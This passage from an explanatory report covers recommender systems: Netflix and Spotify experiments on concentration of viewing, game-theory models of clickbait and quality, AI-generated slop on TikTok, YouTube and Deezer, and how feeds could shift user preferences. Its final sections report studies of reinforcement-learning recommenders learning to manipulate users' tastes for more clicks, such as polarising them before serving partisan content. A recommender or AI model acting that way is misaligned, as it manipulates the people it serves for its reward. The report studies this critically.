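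In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One randomly chosen group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other group got each improvement as engineers released it, including new ways of training the ranking model and changes to how much it learned from plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

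The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each title's share. If four films each have 25% of the viewing, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one film has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would give the same index, which is four in the first case and about 1.9 in the second.

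By the end of the experiment, the concentration index was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays in the group with the improved system. A 1.2% drop is equivalent, for example, to spreading viewing evenly over about 101 titles instead of 100. The change is small, but it came from only two months of routine engineering. The difference was smaller for plays than for recommendations because subscribers can also search for a hit or ignore what the system suggests.

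The most popular 5% of titles lost ground to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue barely changed. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model similar to the earlier quiz show example. When Netflix's system has only a weak signal that somebody would prefer a less popular title, it recommends a hit. A better algorithm gets more information from the same data, so it can recommend the less popular title. Fans of the hits were already getting good recommendations, and the least popular titles had too little data and too few potential fans for the improvement to make much difference.

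Subscribers with the improved system watched for 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The increase in titles suggests that greater personalisation does not have to narrow what one person watches, at least when measured by the number of titles. But that number would be the same if the extra titles were all crime dramas, whereas the Spotify researchers measured variety by category.

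It is less clear whether people liked the new titles better. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes (or to the end, if the title was shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of played titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. The shares they watched for at least 15 and 45 minutes did not change.

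One possible reason is that better recommendations persuaded people to try extra titles that only mildly interested them, which would lower the average without making anyone worse off. Aridor and colleagues tried to adjust for this but could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches. The researchers all worked for Netflix during the project, and the company benefits from the conclusion that its recommender helps viewers find less obvious titles.

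The comparison was also between two versions of an already sophisticated system. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) consider bigger changes. They modelled viewing choices using the records of two million American subscribers, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from, and predicted what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. The model's predictions agreed well with the results of a separate experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent (a correlation of 0.86).

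| Replacement | Days with any viewing | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, an older method of personalising | −4% | +37.5% |

The second row is the closest to broadcasting, because everyone gets the same few suggestions. People would watch on fewer days, and their viewing would be much more concentrated. Viewing would be nearly as concentrated with the older method, a type Netflix used about ten years earlier, even though that method is personalised. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of it, so they may have overstated how much Netflix has improved.

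Random recommendations are a better test of whether Netflix's present system pushes people towards hits. The model predicts that switching to them would reduce the concentration of viewing by only 2.5%, whereas a large fall would be expected if the present system had a strong effect. However, the model infers people's tastes from what they watched while Netflix was making recommendations. If those recommendations helped to make a series popular, the model may attribute that popularity to taste and understate the recommender's effect.

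The Gini coefficient changed by at most about 1% in any of these predictions. It can change little even when the Herfindahl index changes a lot. For example, if ten titles in a catalogue of 100 share all the viewing equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.90 and the Herfindahl index is 0.10. If only five share it equally, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.95, while the Herfindahl index doubles to 0.20. The Herfindahl index is more sensitive to changes among the hits because most titles in a large catalogue get almost no viewing under any system, which keeps the Gini coefficient high.

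The model also helps separate the effect of a good match from the effect of simply showing people a title. Subscribers who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who is not. About 51% of this difference arises because they were already more inclined to watch it, and about 42% because the recommendation affects them more than it would affect others. Only about 7% comes from the boost a recommendation would give any subscriber. A system that recommended the same titles to everyone would lose most of this advantage.

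Better personalisation may do less for music than for Netflix's titles. Spotify had more than 50 million songs in 2019, and a much larger share of them probably have too little data for a better algorithm to help. But the evidence suggests that, among titles that already have an audience, personalised recommendations don't push everybody towards the same hits. Personalisation spread plays more widely in both the Spotify and the Netflix experiments, and the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations did not consistently end up with more popular videos than the people they had copied. Lists of hits and cruder recommenders are more likely to create a mass audience. The podcast experiment suggests that a system can avoid concentrating listeners on the same hits and still narrow the range each one hears.

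## What do creators make when engagement decides who is seen?

The experiments described so far changed what people saw while creators kept making the same things. Over months and years, creators adapt to the ranking. If misleading thumbnails bring in viewers, more videos will have them, and even people who never click on them may have fewer good videos to choose from. An experiment that re-ranks the feeds of a few thousand people cannot detect this, because no creator would change their work for so small a share of their audience. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on mathematical models, and more recently on counts of what people upload now that AI tools have made production almost free.

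### Why quality and clickbait go together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat the problem as a game between creators who compete for a place in the feed. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality (q) and how much trickery (g) to put into it. Trickery covers anything that raises engagement at the viewer's expense, such as a clickbait title or a needlessly angry tone. In a simple version of the game:

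engagement = q + g

viewer's benefit = q − g + a

creator's cost = q + kg

Here a is what an item is worth to the viewer if its creator makes no effort, and k is the effort needed for a unit of trickery. k is less than 1 because trickery takes less effort than quality. For example, rewording a post to make it sensational is quicker than checking its facts. The platform shows the viewer the item with the highest engagement, but leaves out any item with a negative benefit because the viewer would not watch it. The winning creator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, though all of them have already put in their effort.

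Suppose a is 0, k is 0.5 and a creator has 0.6 to spend. Spending it all on quality gives an engagement of 0.6. Spending it all on trickery would give 1.2, but the viewer would be worse off by 1.2 and would not watch. The best choice is to use as much trickery as the viewer will accept for the quality offered, which is 0.4 of each. That costs 0.4 + 0.2 and gives an engagement of 0.8. A creator with 0.9 to spend would choose 0.6 of each, so quality and trickery rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever viewers are all alike and trickery costs something. This pattern would explain why a carefully made documentary might still have a lurid thumbnail.

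Creators also have to decide how much to spend. If one always spent 0.6, a rival could win every time by spending 0.61. With two creators, the equilibrium is for each to pick an amount at random between 0 and 1. A creator who spends 0.6 then wins 60% of the time and breaks even on average. The winning item costs two-thirds to make on average, because that is the average of the higher of two such amounts.

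### When trickery gets more expensive

In this game, creators put less into quality when trickery costs more. The average quality of what viewers watch is 0.67 when trickery is free, 0.53 when a unit of it costs 0.25, and 0.44 when a unit costs 0.5. Creators still need trickery to compete, so they spend more of their budget on it and have less left for quality.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that a platform could raise the average quality of what people watch by publishing its ranking formula. Part of the effort of gaming a ranking is finding out what it rewards, so publishing the formula would make trickery easier. But in this example, publishing it would lead to better-made videos without making viewers any happier. Viewers get no benefit however easy trickery is, because each unit of quality comes with a unit of trickery that cancels it out.

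Viewers can even do better with random recommendations. Suppose a is 0.5, so an item that nobody has worked on is still worth something, as a friend's holiday photograph might be. The table compares three ways of ranking when there are two creators and trickery takes no effort.

| Ranking | Average quality watched | Average trickery | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
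| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

With engagement ranking, creators add trickery until the viewer gains nothing. With random recommendations, they have no reason to add quality or trickery, so the viewer gets the plain item. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations are better for viewers whenever viewers are alike and a is positive. If a is zero or negative, viewers gain nothing under either system. If some viewers tolerate trickery better than others, either system can be better for viewers.

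In the game, engagement ranking leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations would, but the content they watch takes much more effort to make. If quality is measured by production effort, engagement ranking improves it.

Ranking by quality is best for viewers, but a platform can't observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from users, even if it is sparse and unreliable. They also show that ranking by quality could benefit the platform commercially when viewers differ widely in how much trickery they tolerate. Under engagement ranking, each creator then aims at one group of viewers and has little to gain from investing in quality. In one such case with ten groups, the average quality watched is at most 0.1 with engagement ranking and 0.67 with quality ranking. With enough groups, engagement ranking also produces less engagement than quality ranking.

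The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues can be written as a version of this game, with the feed's impulsive pull as the trickery. But the game assumes that viewers know what an item is worth to them before they watch, and misleading clickbait titles work because viewers don't. A creator who can fool people has less need of quality to make up for the trickery, so the link between quality and trickery is probably weaker in practice.

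### A check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues tested the link using ratings by 1,730 people from Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey. They used a tweet's likes as a sign of its quality, and readers' ratings of how angry its author seemed as a measure of trickery. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were 0.09 and 0.14, respectively, for political tweets, and 0.05 and 0.004 for other tweets, with the 0.004 indistinguishable from zero.

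The correlations are weak, possibly because people use the anger scale differently, as Immorlica and colleagues suggest. A bigger problem is that likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the two will go together even when angry tweets are no better than calm ones. Likes also rose with many other emotions in the survey, including pleasant ones, so the result may show only that emotional tweets are more popular. A convincing test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on engagement, such as the publisher ratings Moehring used for news on Reddit.

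### Why songs got shorter

Music provides better evidence that creators adapt, because song length is easy to measure. Schnidman (2026) explains in *Playing to the Algorithm* how Spotify's payments encourage short songs. A play earns money once it lasts more than 30 seconds, and a song's share of the royalties normally depends on its share of all such plays. An hour of three-minute songs contains 20 paid plays and an hour of four-minute songs contains 15, so the shorter songs earn a third more for the same listening time.

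This incentive would exist without recommendations, but Spotify's recommender adds to it by favouring songs that people finish over those they abandon. Human-curated playlists can have a similar effect. According to *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting*, curators can add or replace tracks based on skips and saves. At Google Play Music, now part of YouTube Music, curators used a score that combined average play length with skips or thumbs-up ratings.

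Schnidman finds that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, became 40 seconds shorter as streaming and recommender systems arrived, while listeners' preferences about length did not change significantly. However, songs were already getting shorter before streaming, and the effect of recommendations can't be separated from that of payments by timing alone.

To isolate the recommender's effect, Schnidman modeled the music industry using a sample of 100,000 Spotify listening sessions from summer 2018. The data show whether people chose a song themselves or got it from an algorithmic playlist or radio station. Listeners were more likely to play longer songs, but the recommender was more likely to offer shorter ones. In the model, record companies release a song if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost. Revenue depends on how often the recommender offers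 the song and how often people then play it, so companies release shorter songs than listeners would choose.

Schnidman then calculated what would happen if Spotify recommended songs at random. In the 2026 version, the songs on offer would be eight seconds longer on average, but companies would release fewer of them, and the value listeners get from the service would fall by about 2%. Two earlier versions, Schnidman (2024) and Schnidman (2025), reached the same conclusions with different numbers.

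| Version | Cost of releasing a Top 200 song | Change in song length | Change in listeners' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $80,000 | +8 seconds | −4% |
| August 2025 | $170,000 | +33 seconds | −4% |
| May 2026 | $1.9 million | +8 seconds | −2% |

The two earlier versions also found that songs would vary more in length. The newest version still concludes that recommendations have reduced the variety of music while benefiting listeners overall. That conclusion is more dependable than any of the figures, because the estimated cost of a song rose more than twentyfold between versions, and the effect on length quadrupled and then fell back.

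Whether recommendations make songs shorter or longer depends on what they are compared with. If Spotify recommended the same popular songs to everybody, songs would be three seconds shorter than they are now and welfare would fall by about 5%. The analysis of what companies release covers songs that reached Spotify's Top 200, so it provides little evidence about musicians with small audiences. If the 8-second and 40-second figures are roughly comparable, most of the shortening came from something other than recommendations, and the payment rule is an obvious candidate.

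Royalties can also affect what a platform promotes. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which, if royalties vary with the quality of content, a streaming company steers people towards whatever is cheapest for it. In the model, this harms listeners and the sellers of better content. A company that ranked strictly by engagement would not do this.

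### When making things costs almost nothing

AI slop is cheap AI-generated content made in bulk to collect views or plays. Simple arithmetic shows why people make so much of it. Suppose one video in 1,000 goes viral and earns $2,000, while the rest earn nothing. The average video then earns $2. Someone who spends $100 filming each video will lose money, but someone who generates them for 20 cents each makes an average profit of $1.80, or $18,000 on 10,000 videos. This can work even if the ranking doesn't favour these videos, as long as one occasionally goes viral.

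404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes thousands of people working this way. They make AI-narrated clips of the ocean, lists of fun facts written by ChatGPT and slideshows of other people's tweets. An industry sells them templates, editing tools, ready-made accounts and advice on going viral.

Even when creators make a lot of bad content, viewers may not see it. Formulas from Immorlica and colleagues show how much the content that is made can differ from the content that is seen as more creators compete. This comparison assumes that trickery takes no effort and a is 0.

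| Creators competing | Average quality of everything made | Average quality of what viewers watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With 100 creators, most make almost no effort because they will probably lose, and the average item is close to worthless. But what viewers watch is only a quarter worse than with two creators, so judging the platform by its uploads would exaggerate the decline in what people see.

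This result depends on the platform knowing how engaging every item is. A real platform has to show a new video to some people to find out, and the more slop there is, the more time those people spend testing it. The game also limits each creator to one item, which leaves out the mass production that makes slop profitable. To find out whether slop reaches people, researchers have to look at feeds and listening records as well as uploads.

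### How much slop does a new TikTok account see?

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in May 2026, examined 10,742 featured videos on the pages for popular tags in 20 categories. In the children's category, 57.4% were AI slop, as were 97 out of 100 videos under the tag #cartoonkids. The share was about a third in science and education, health, and history, but under 2% in fitness, music, and fashion.

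The researchers also opened a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos on its For You feed, or 59%, as slop. In the same test with a new YouTube account in 2025, they classified 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, as slop. TikTok's rate was almost three times YouTube's, but AI videos became much more common between the two tests.

Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content that people generate automatically and distribute to get views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. But it counted a video as slop if it had obvious AI-generated visuals, or was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover. A careful history lesson with AI animation would therefore count, while a worthless video with convincing AI footage might not. This makes the figures a better measure of how much content looks AI-generated than of how much is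 bad.

The 59% figure comes from a single account, as Southern (2026) notes in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. An account opened in another city or a week later might have seen a very different mix. TikTok also adjusts the feed to how people scroll, so a tester who pauses to decide whether a video is AI-generated may get more videos like it. Kapwing also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a video-editing platform (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*), and its customers include people who make videos for feeds like these.

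The count also doesn't show that TikTok amplifies slop. TikTok starts new users on popular videos suited to a broad audience, so the test is little evidence of what it shows people once it has learned their tastes. To measure amplification, researchers would also need to know slop's share of all the videos TikTok could have shown. If that share were 70%, a feed that was 59% slop would mean TikTok was suppressing it. The test does show that a lot of AI-generated video gets past whatever filters TikTok uses for new users, which is a reasonable complaint, especially if those users are children.

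### Half of the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published figures on both the supply of AI-generated music and how much people listen to it. It has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 a day. The later figures in the table come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) and Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The daily total for April 2026 matches one cited by the law firm Venable (2026).

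| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | under 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that somebody used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. It hardly matters to people who do this whether anyone likes the music. If the same proportion applied to the latest figures, genuine streams of AI tracks would make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. In 2026, a musician in North Carolina pleaded guilty in a streaming fraud case that involved hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to Venable.

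The wide gap between uploads and streams exaggerates how thoroughly listeners have rejected AI music. Uploads are all new, while streams include decades of older songs. Most new songs by human musicians get few plays too. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, which limits their audience, so the figures can't show how AI tracks would fare under an ordinary engagement ranking. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it gains if the industry regards AI music as a serious problem.

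In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer reports that more than 53,000 people joined in October from other services, which have different policies, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of people in eight countries, 74% of those who used streaming services thought they had none. So AI music reaches many people without their knowing it, although one track is a low threshold. If only one saved song in 500 were AI-generated, we would expect 57% of people with 420 saved songs to have at least one.

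In a 2025 survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 97% of people failed to distinguish AI-generated songs from a real one in a blind test, so it is hard to argue that AI music sounds worse than other music, at least on a casual hearing. People may still object to it for other reasons. In the 2026 survey, 69% thought it threatened artists' livelihoods and 54% expected it to lead to more generic, low-quality music. Michigan Public reports that a survey by the data company Luminate found interest in AI music falling, though about a third of people were indifferent.

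### Removals and payment rules

In January 2026 YouTube shut down 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Some of the views may have been fake or accidental, but the totals are hard to explain if nobody was watching, and YouTube's recommendations had presumably helped these channels find an audience.

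YouTube has also acted against much smaller channels. 凤凰网科技's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, describes research at Google on how YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months. The researchers looked for fast uploading, repeated templates and other signs that accounts were working together, rather than judging videos one by one. This exploits the main weakness of slop as a business, its need for volume. Kapwing estimates that one popular slop channel may have earned as much as $4.25 million a year before YouTube stopped it from making money on the site.

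Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. Since April 2024, it has also paid nothing for songs that get fewer than 1,000 plays a year. Someone who uploads 10,000 tracks and gets 500 plays a year on each would earn nothing from five million plays. The rule would do less to stop a fraudster who concentrates fake plays on fewer songs.

Spotify's payment scheme also takes money from real musicians. A person with one song and 900 genuine plays gets nothing, just like the spammer. Sharma (2026) puts the royalties affected at about $40 million and argues that large record companies benefit. The article, *Spotify Shifts Payments from Smaller Artists to Big Labels*, appeared in a newsletter from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In May 2026, Mark Kratter, a lawyer and musician, filed a complaint in Connecticut claiming that the scheme breaks state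 law.

Deezer's rules target AI more directly. In July 2026, the company announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). It also plans to let users exclude AI music from search results before the end of the year. Deleting unplayed tracks shrinks the catalogue without changing what anybody hears, so it addresses the volume of AI uploads but not amplification.

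Platforms have not always had a reason to act against slop. Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University quoted in the Chinese summary, says that slop initially increased engagement on many platforms but later became a burden, as users struggled to find good content. Similarly, when YouTube and Facebook experimented with demoting clickbait, they lost engagement in the short term and gained it later.

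### Human creators caught in the clean-up

The available signs of slop also fit people who do honest work. Many YouTube channels have never shown a presenter's face, including some whose owners write, narrate and edit everything themselves. Constantin reports that "faceless" creators are losing out because the ranking now favours people who appear on camera. Media specialists have raised a similar concern about Google looking for fast uploading and repeated templates, since a prolific creator with a fixed format could match both. YouTube replied that the research does not reflect all of its safeguards, some of which protect creators who use AI tools for legitimate purposes.

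The same problem has appeared with writing. Substack, which hosts newsletters, introduced a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a post. Some writers complained that it had wrongly flagged their work, and that they had to prove they wrote it themselves when nobody could explain the score to them. A detector that is wrong about 1% of human work would flag 10,000 of every million human-made items, and the platform would need a way to hear appeals.

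YouTube is testing a survey in which viewers rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. This measures quality more directly than counting uploads would, and YouTube already uses surveys in ranking. But the survey combines two questions, whether a video is bad and whether AI made it. Viewers might give a good video a poor rating because its narrator sounds artificial, or fail to mark down a careless one because it looks real. Constantin also reports fears that Google could use the answers to train its own video models. That might help the models produce slop that viewers no longer recognise.

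## How could a recommender change what people want?

Creators adapt their work to suit a ranking, and viewers' tastes might adapt too. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person wants, rather than in what a platform shows them. If recommenders cause such shifts, we can't safely judge a feed by whether it gives people what they want, because a company could pass that test by making people easier to satisfy.

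### Five changes that look alike

Suppose someone watched hardly any political videos in January and watches an hour of them every day in June. At least five changes could produce this viewing history.

| What changed | How it might have happened | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A want | Watching gave them a taste for political argument | They still choose it on another service, after thinking it over |
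| A belief | They became convinced that a new law threatens their job | Their interest fades if they learn that it doesn't |
| A habit | They began opening the app at breakfast without thinking | They would not choose it in advance, and a long break ends it |
| The accounts they follow | They followed ten commentators in one evening | It stops when they unfollow them |
| The system's profile of them | The system detected an interest they already had | They were reading about politics elsewhere in January |

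A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, not in the recommender's profile of them. A button that resets the profile would do nothing for someone whose tastes have changed.

Researchers do not always separate these cases. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. But their example of two students, Alice and Bob, shows how little a click reveals. Both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he has spotted his friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, although only Alice is likely to want an article about national politics next.

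Averages can also mislead when some users leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can change its audience by driving some people away. If half of a platform's users click on 20% of political posts and the other half on 60%, the average is 40%. If everyone in the first group leaves, the average rises to 60% even though nobody's tastes have changed.

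### How tastes could drift without a plan

Recommenders learn from behaviour that earlier recommendations have already influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose an item based partly on its appeal and partly on its position in the list. The researchers compared several kinds of recommender with an ideal one that knew exactly how much each user would get from each item.

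In the study, a recommender trained only once briefly made similar users' choices a little more alike than they were under the ideal system. When it was retrained after every round, the choices kept converging, with no matching gain for users. The users who benefited least from their choices were generally those whose choices had converged the most. Users' tastes never changed, though someone studying the records could have concluded that they were becoming uniform.

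The loop becomes stronger if people also come to like what they are shown. Franklin (2022) argues in a slide presentation that people accept and like a type of content more as they see more of it. Franklin also cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded preferences, and participants often changed their views to match. If feeds have a similar effect, a mistaken profile could gradually become accurate.

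Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, turned this idea into a model. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, which rises by a small step δ when they click on the item and falls by δ when they see it and ignore it:

chance of a click = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

A user whose interest, μ, is 0 clicks half the time, rising to 73% of the time when μ is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Each click raises μ by δ and each non-click lowers it by δ, so if δ is 0.01, going from 1 to 3 takes 200 more clicks than non-clicks. Interest above zero tends to keep rising because clicks outnumber non-clicks, and interest below zero tends to keep falling. At exactly zero, chance determines whether interest rises or falls, so two people who start with the same tastes could end up with very different ones.

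Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. For some items, clicking reduced the user's interest. Under every system except random recommendation, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. This happened even when the system showed the user's current favourites. Tastes changed fastest under a system that picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click. Picking items this way was also the best way to get clicks in the long run.

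The best remedies for the drift in the simulation were continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that no item came up too often. But adding a small amount of randomness to the system that showed current favourites accelerated the drift, because the system came across items by chance whose appeal grew faster.

How much a recommender changes what people want depends heavily on whether anything pulls them back. In that simulation, nothing stops an interest from growing, although real people do get bored. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that opinions tend to return to where they started. Suppose an opinion starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the feed always recommends content at 1. Each new opinion is 40% the original opinion, 20% the current one and 40% the recommendation. If the person always clicks,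 their opinion settles at 0.5. If they then stop clicking, the original and current opinions keep their relative weights, so the opinion shrinks by two-thirds at each step and soon returns to 0.

In this model, users who notice themselves drifting can click less and less until the feed no longer affects them directly, though friends who still use it may influence them. The argument that a feed changes what people want is much stronger for interests that persist after they stop using it than for those that soon fade, but neither model can show which interests persist.

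### When changing the user pays

A system that shows people their current favourites changes their tastes only as a side effect. With reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward, including reward that arrives later, so it can gain reward by changing people's tastes.

Suppose a recommender gets 0.5 clicks a day by serving a user's present tastes. If it serves outrage instead, it gets only 0.3 clicks a day for three days, but by then the user has acquired a taste for outrage and clicks 0.9 times a day.

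| Total clicks after | Present tastes | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 days | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 days | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 days | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 days | 5.0 | 7.2 |

In this example, a system that maximises clicks over one day serves what people already like, while one that maximises clicks over ten days serves outrage, which leads from day five. Engineers often give later rewards less weight instead of setting a fixed end date. The system still serves outrage if a click tomorrow counts for more than about 0.69 of a click today.

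The strategy also has to work on enough people. If those who resist go on clicking 0.3 times a day, showing outrage gets more clicks over ten days than catering to present tastes only if it converts at least about 48% of users. If the system can detect failure after three days and go back to showing those people what they like, converting about 21% is enough, so better information about users makes the strategy more attractive.

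The same numbers could describe someone who is puzzled by opera for three evenings and then enjoys it for life. A reward based on clicks would be the same for opera as for outrage.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a well-known version of the argument. In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that the way to maximise clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to whatever comes next. An algorithm can do this using only a history of clicks, without any concept of a person. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell listed among the risks of existing AI that recommenders gradually change people's preferences to make them more predictable consumers. He was more cautious in the interview, where he called the available evidence suggestive but "not conclusive" and noted that the companies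 keep the relevant data to themselves. He said the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people was based on mathematical models.

A user is valuable to a system that maximises clicks if they have a strong interest that the platform can easily supply. Being predictable is not enough, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but adds no clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would discover a strategy like this. They define user tampering as recommending something different from what the system would have learned to recommend if its choices could not affect users' preferences. In their simulation, the system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other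 sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75%.

The algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended content from the opposing side, even though this got few clicks. In the second half, it recommended content from the user's own side, by which time the user had become more partisan. It did the same to users who were not in its training data, but not to a centrist, whose preferences its recommendations could not change.

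A much cruder system earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the time and then sticking with the most successful source. The algorithm therefore gained little from tampering, but it learned to do it every time the researchers retrained it. If real feeds are similar, companies could rule out tampering without losing many clicks, but they should not expect it to be absent by default. The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so their result shows that an algorithm can find and exploit such an effect but does not show that real feeds have one.

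### How far ahead do real rankers look?

Many rankers predict only the next action, such as a click or the minutes someone will spend on a video. This training does not reward recommendations that get fewer clicks today but lead to more next week. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that reinforcement learning methods are still largely experimental and that few companies use them widely in live products. They add that training for retention is difficult because the data are sparse and arrive late.

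Companies' own papers describe some large exceptions. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports on a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that uses reinforcement learning to build relationships between viewers and video creators. Kuaishou ran it on a live-streaming feed for more than 20 million users from July to October 2024 to raise revenue. It later increased watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% on the company's short-video feed.

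*RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video platform with 40 million users. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a system that always chose the best next video. The recommender looked ahead only to the end of the session. That is too short a period for the ten-day strategy, but it might be long enough for a system to learn what makes a session hard to leave.

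Researchers at Pinterest instead predict whether a user will save an image and come back to it on a later day, and rank images partly by that prediction. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes this approach, states that they knew of no reinforcement learning method that explicitly targeted long-term return visits at Pinterest's scale. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) also uses predictions of later behaviour, on a video platform with 23 million users.

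Ranking by predicted return visits creates a weaker incentive to change what people want than planning does. In the worked example, one day of outrage achieves nothing unless two more follow, so a ranker that credits each item separately might never learn this strategy. It could still learn to favour an item that changes people's behaviour on its own, such as the first episode of a long series. Published evidence up to 2026 shows reinforcement learning in live products and growing use of delayed rewards, but not a feed that plans over weeks how to change a person's tastes.

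A good reply to the point about short-sighted rankers is that companies choose between them using longer tests. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that Kuaishou judged one ranking change partly by daily users and seven-day retention, in a long test on 10% of its traffic. Suppose one ranker happens to serve present tastes and another happens to serve outrage, with the results in the table above. The first would win a four-day test, but the second would win a five-day test. A company running the longer test would then choose the second, even though neither ranker planned anything and the engineers may not know why it won.

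Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a simple game. In each round an agent could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in that round and raised it by 1 in the next. Agents that learned only from the current round's reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many such agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large groups the agents often cooperated, although each still learned only from the current round's reward. The researchers describe this as selection revealing an incentive that the short-sighted training had hidden.

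They found something similar with a simulated news recommender, which they scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Selection made it more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. One remedy is to keep moving each learner to a different group of users, so that it does not benefit from changes it has caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

A company's tests probably exert much weaker pressure than this. Engineers can try only a limited number of rankers on live users, and the differences in retention are tiny. The change at Kuaishou raised daily users by 0.069%, with a margin of error from 0.01% to 0.13%. A ranker can also win a long test by serving people better. The Kuaishou change aimed to recover interests the old training had suppressed, and it made recommendations more diverse. Facebook and YouTube likewise found that the benefits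 of demoting poor content appeared only in longer tests. Winning a retention test is therefore not evidence that a ranker has shifted people's preferences, although short-sighted training doesn't rule out such a shift.

### Predicting a shift before release

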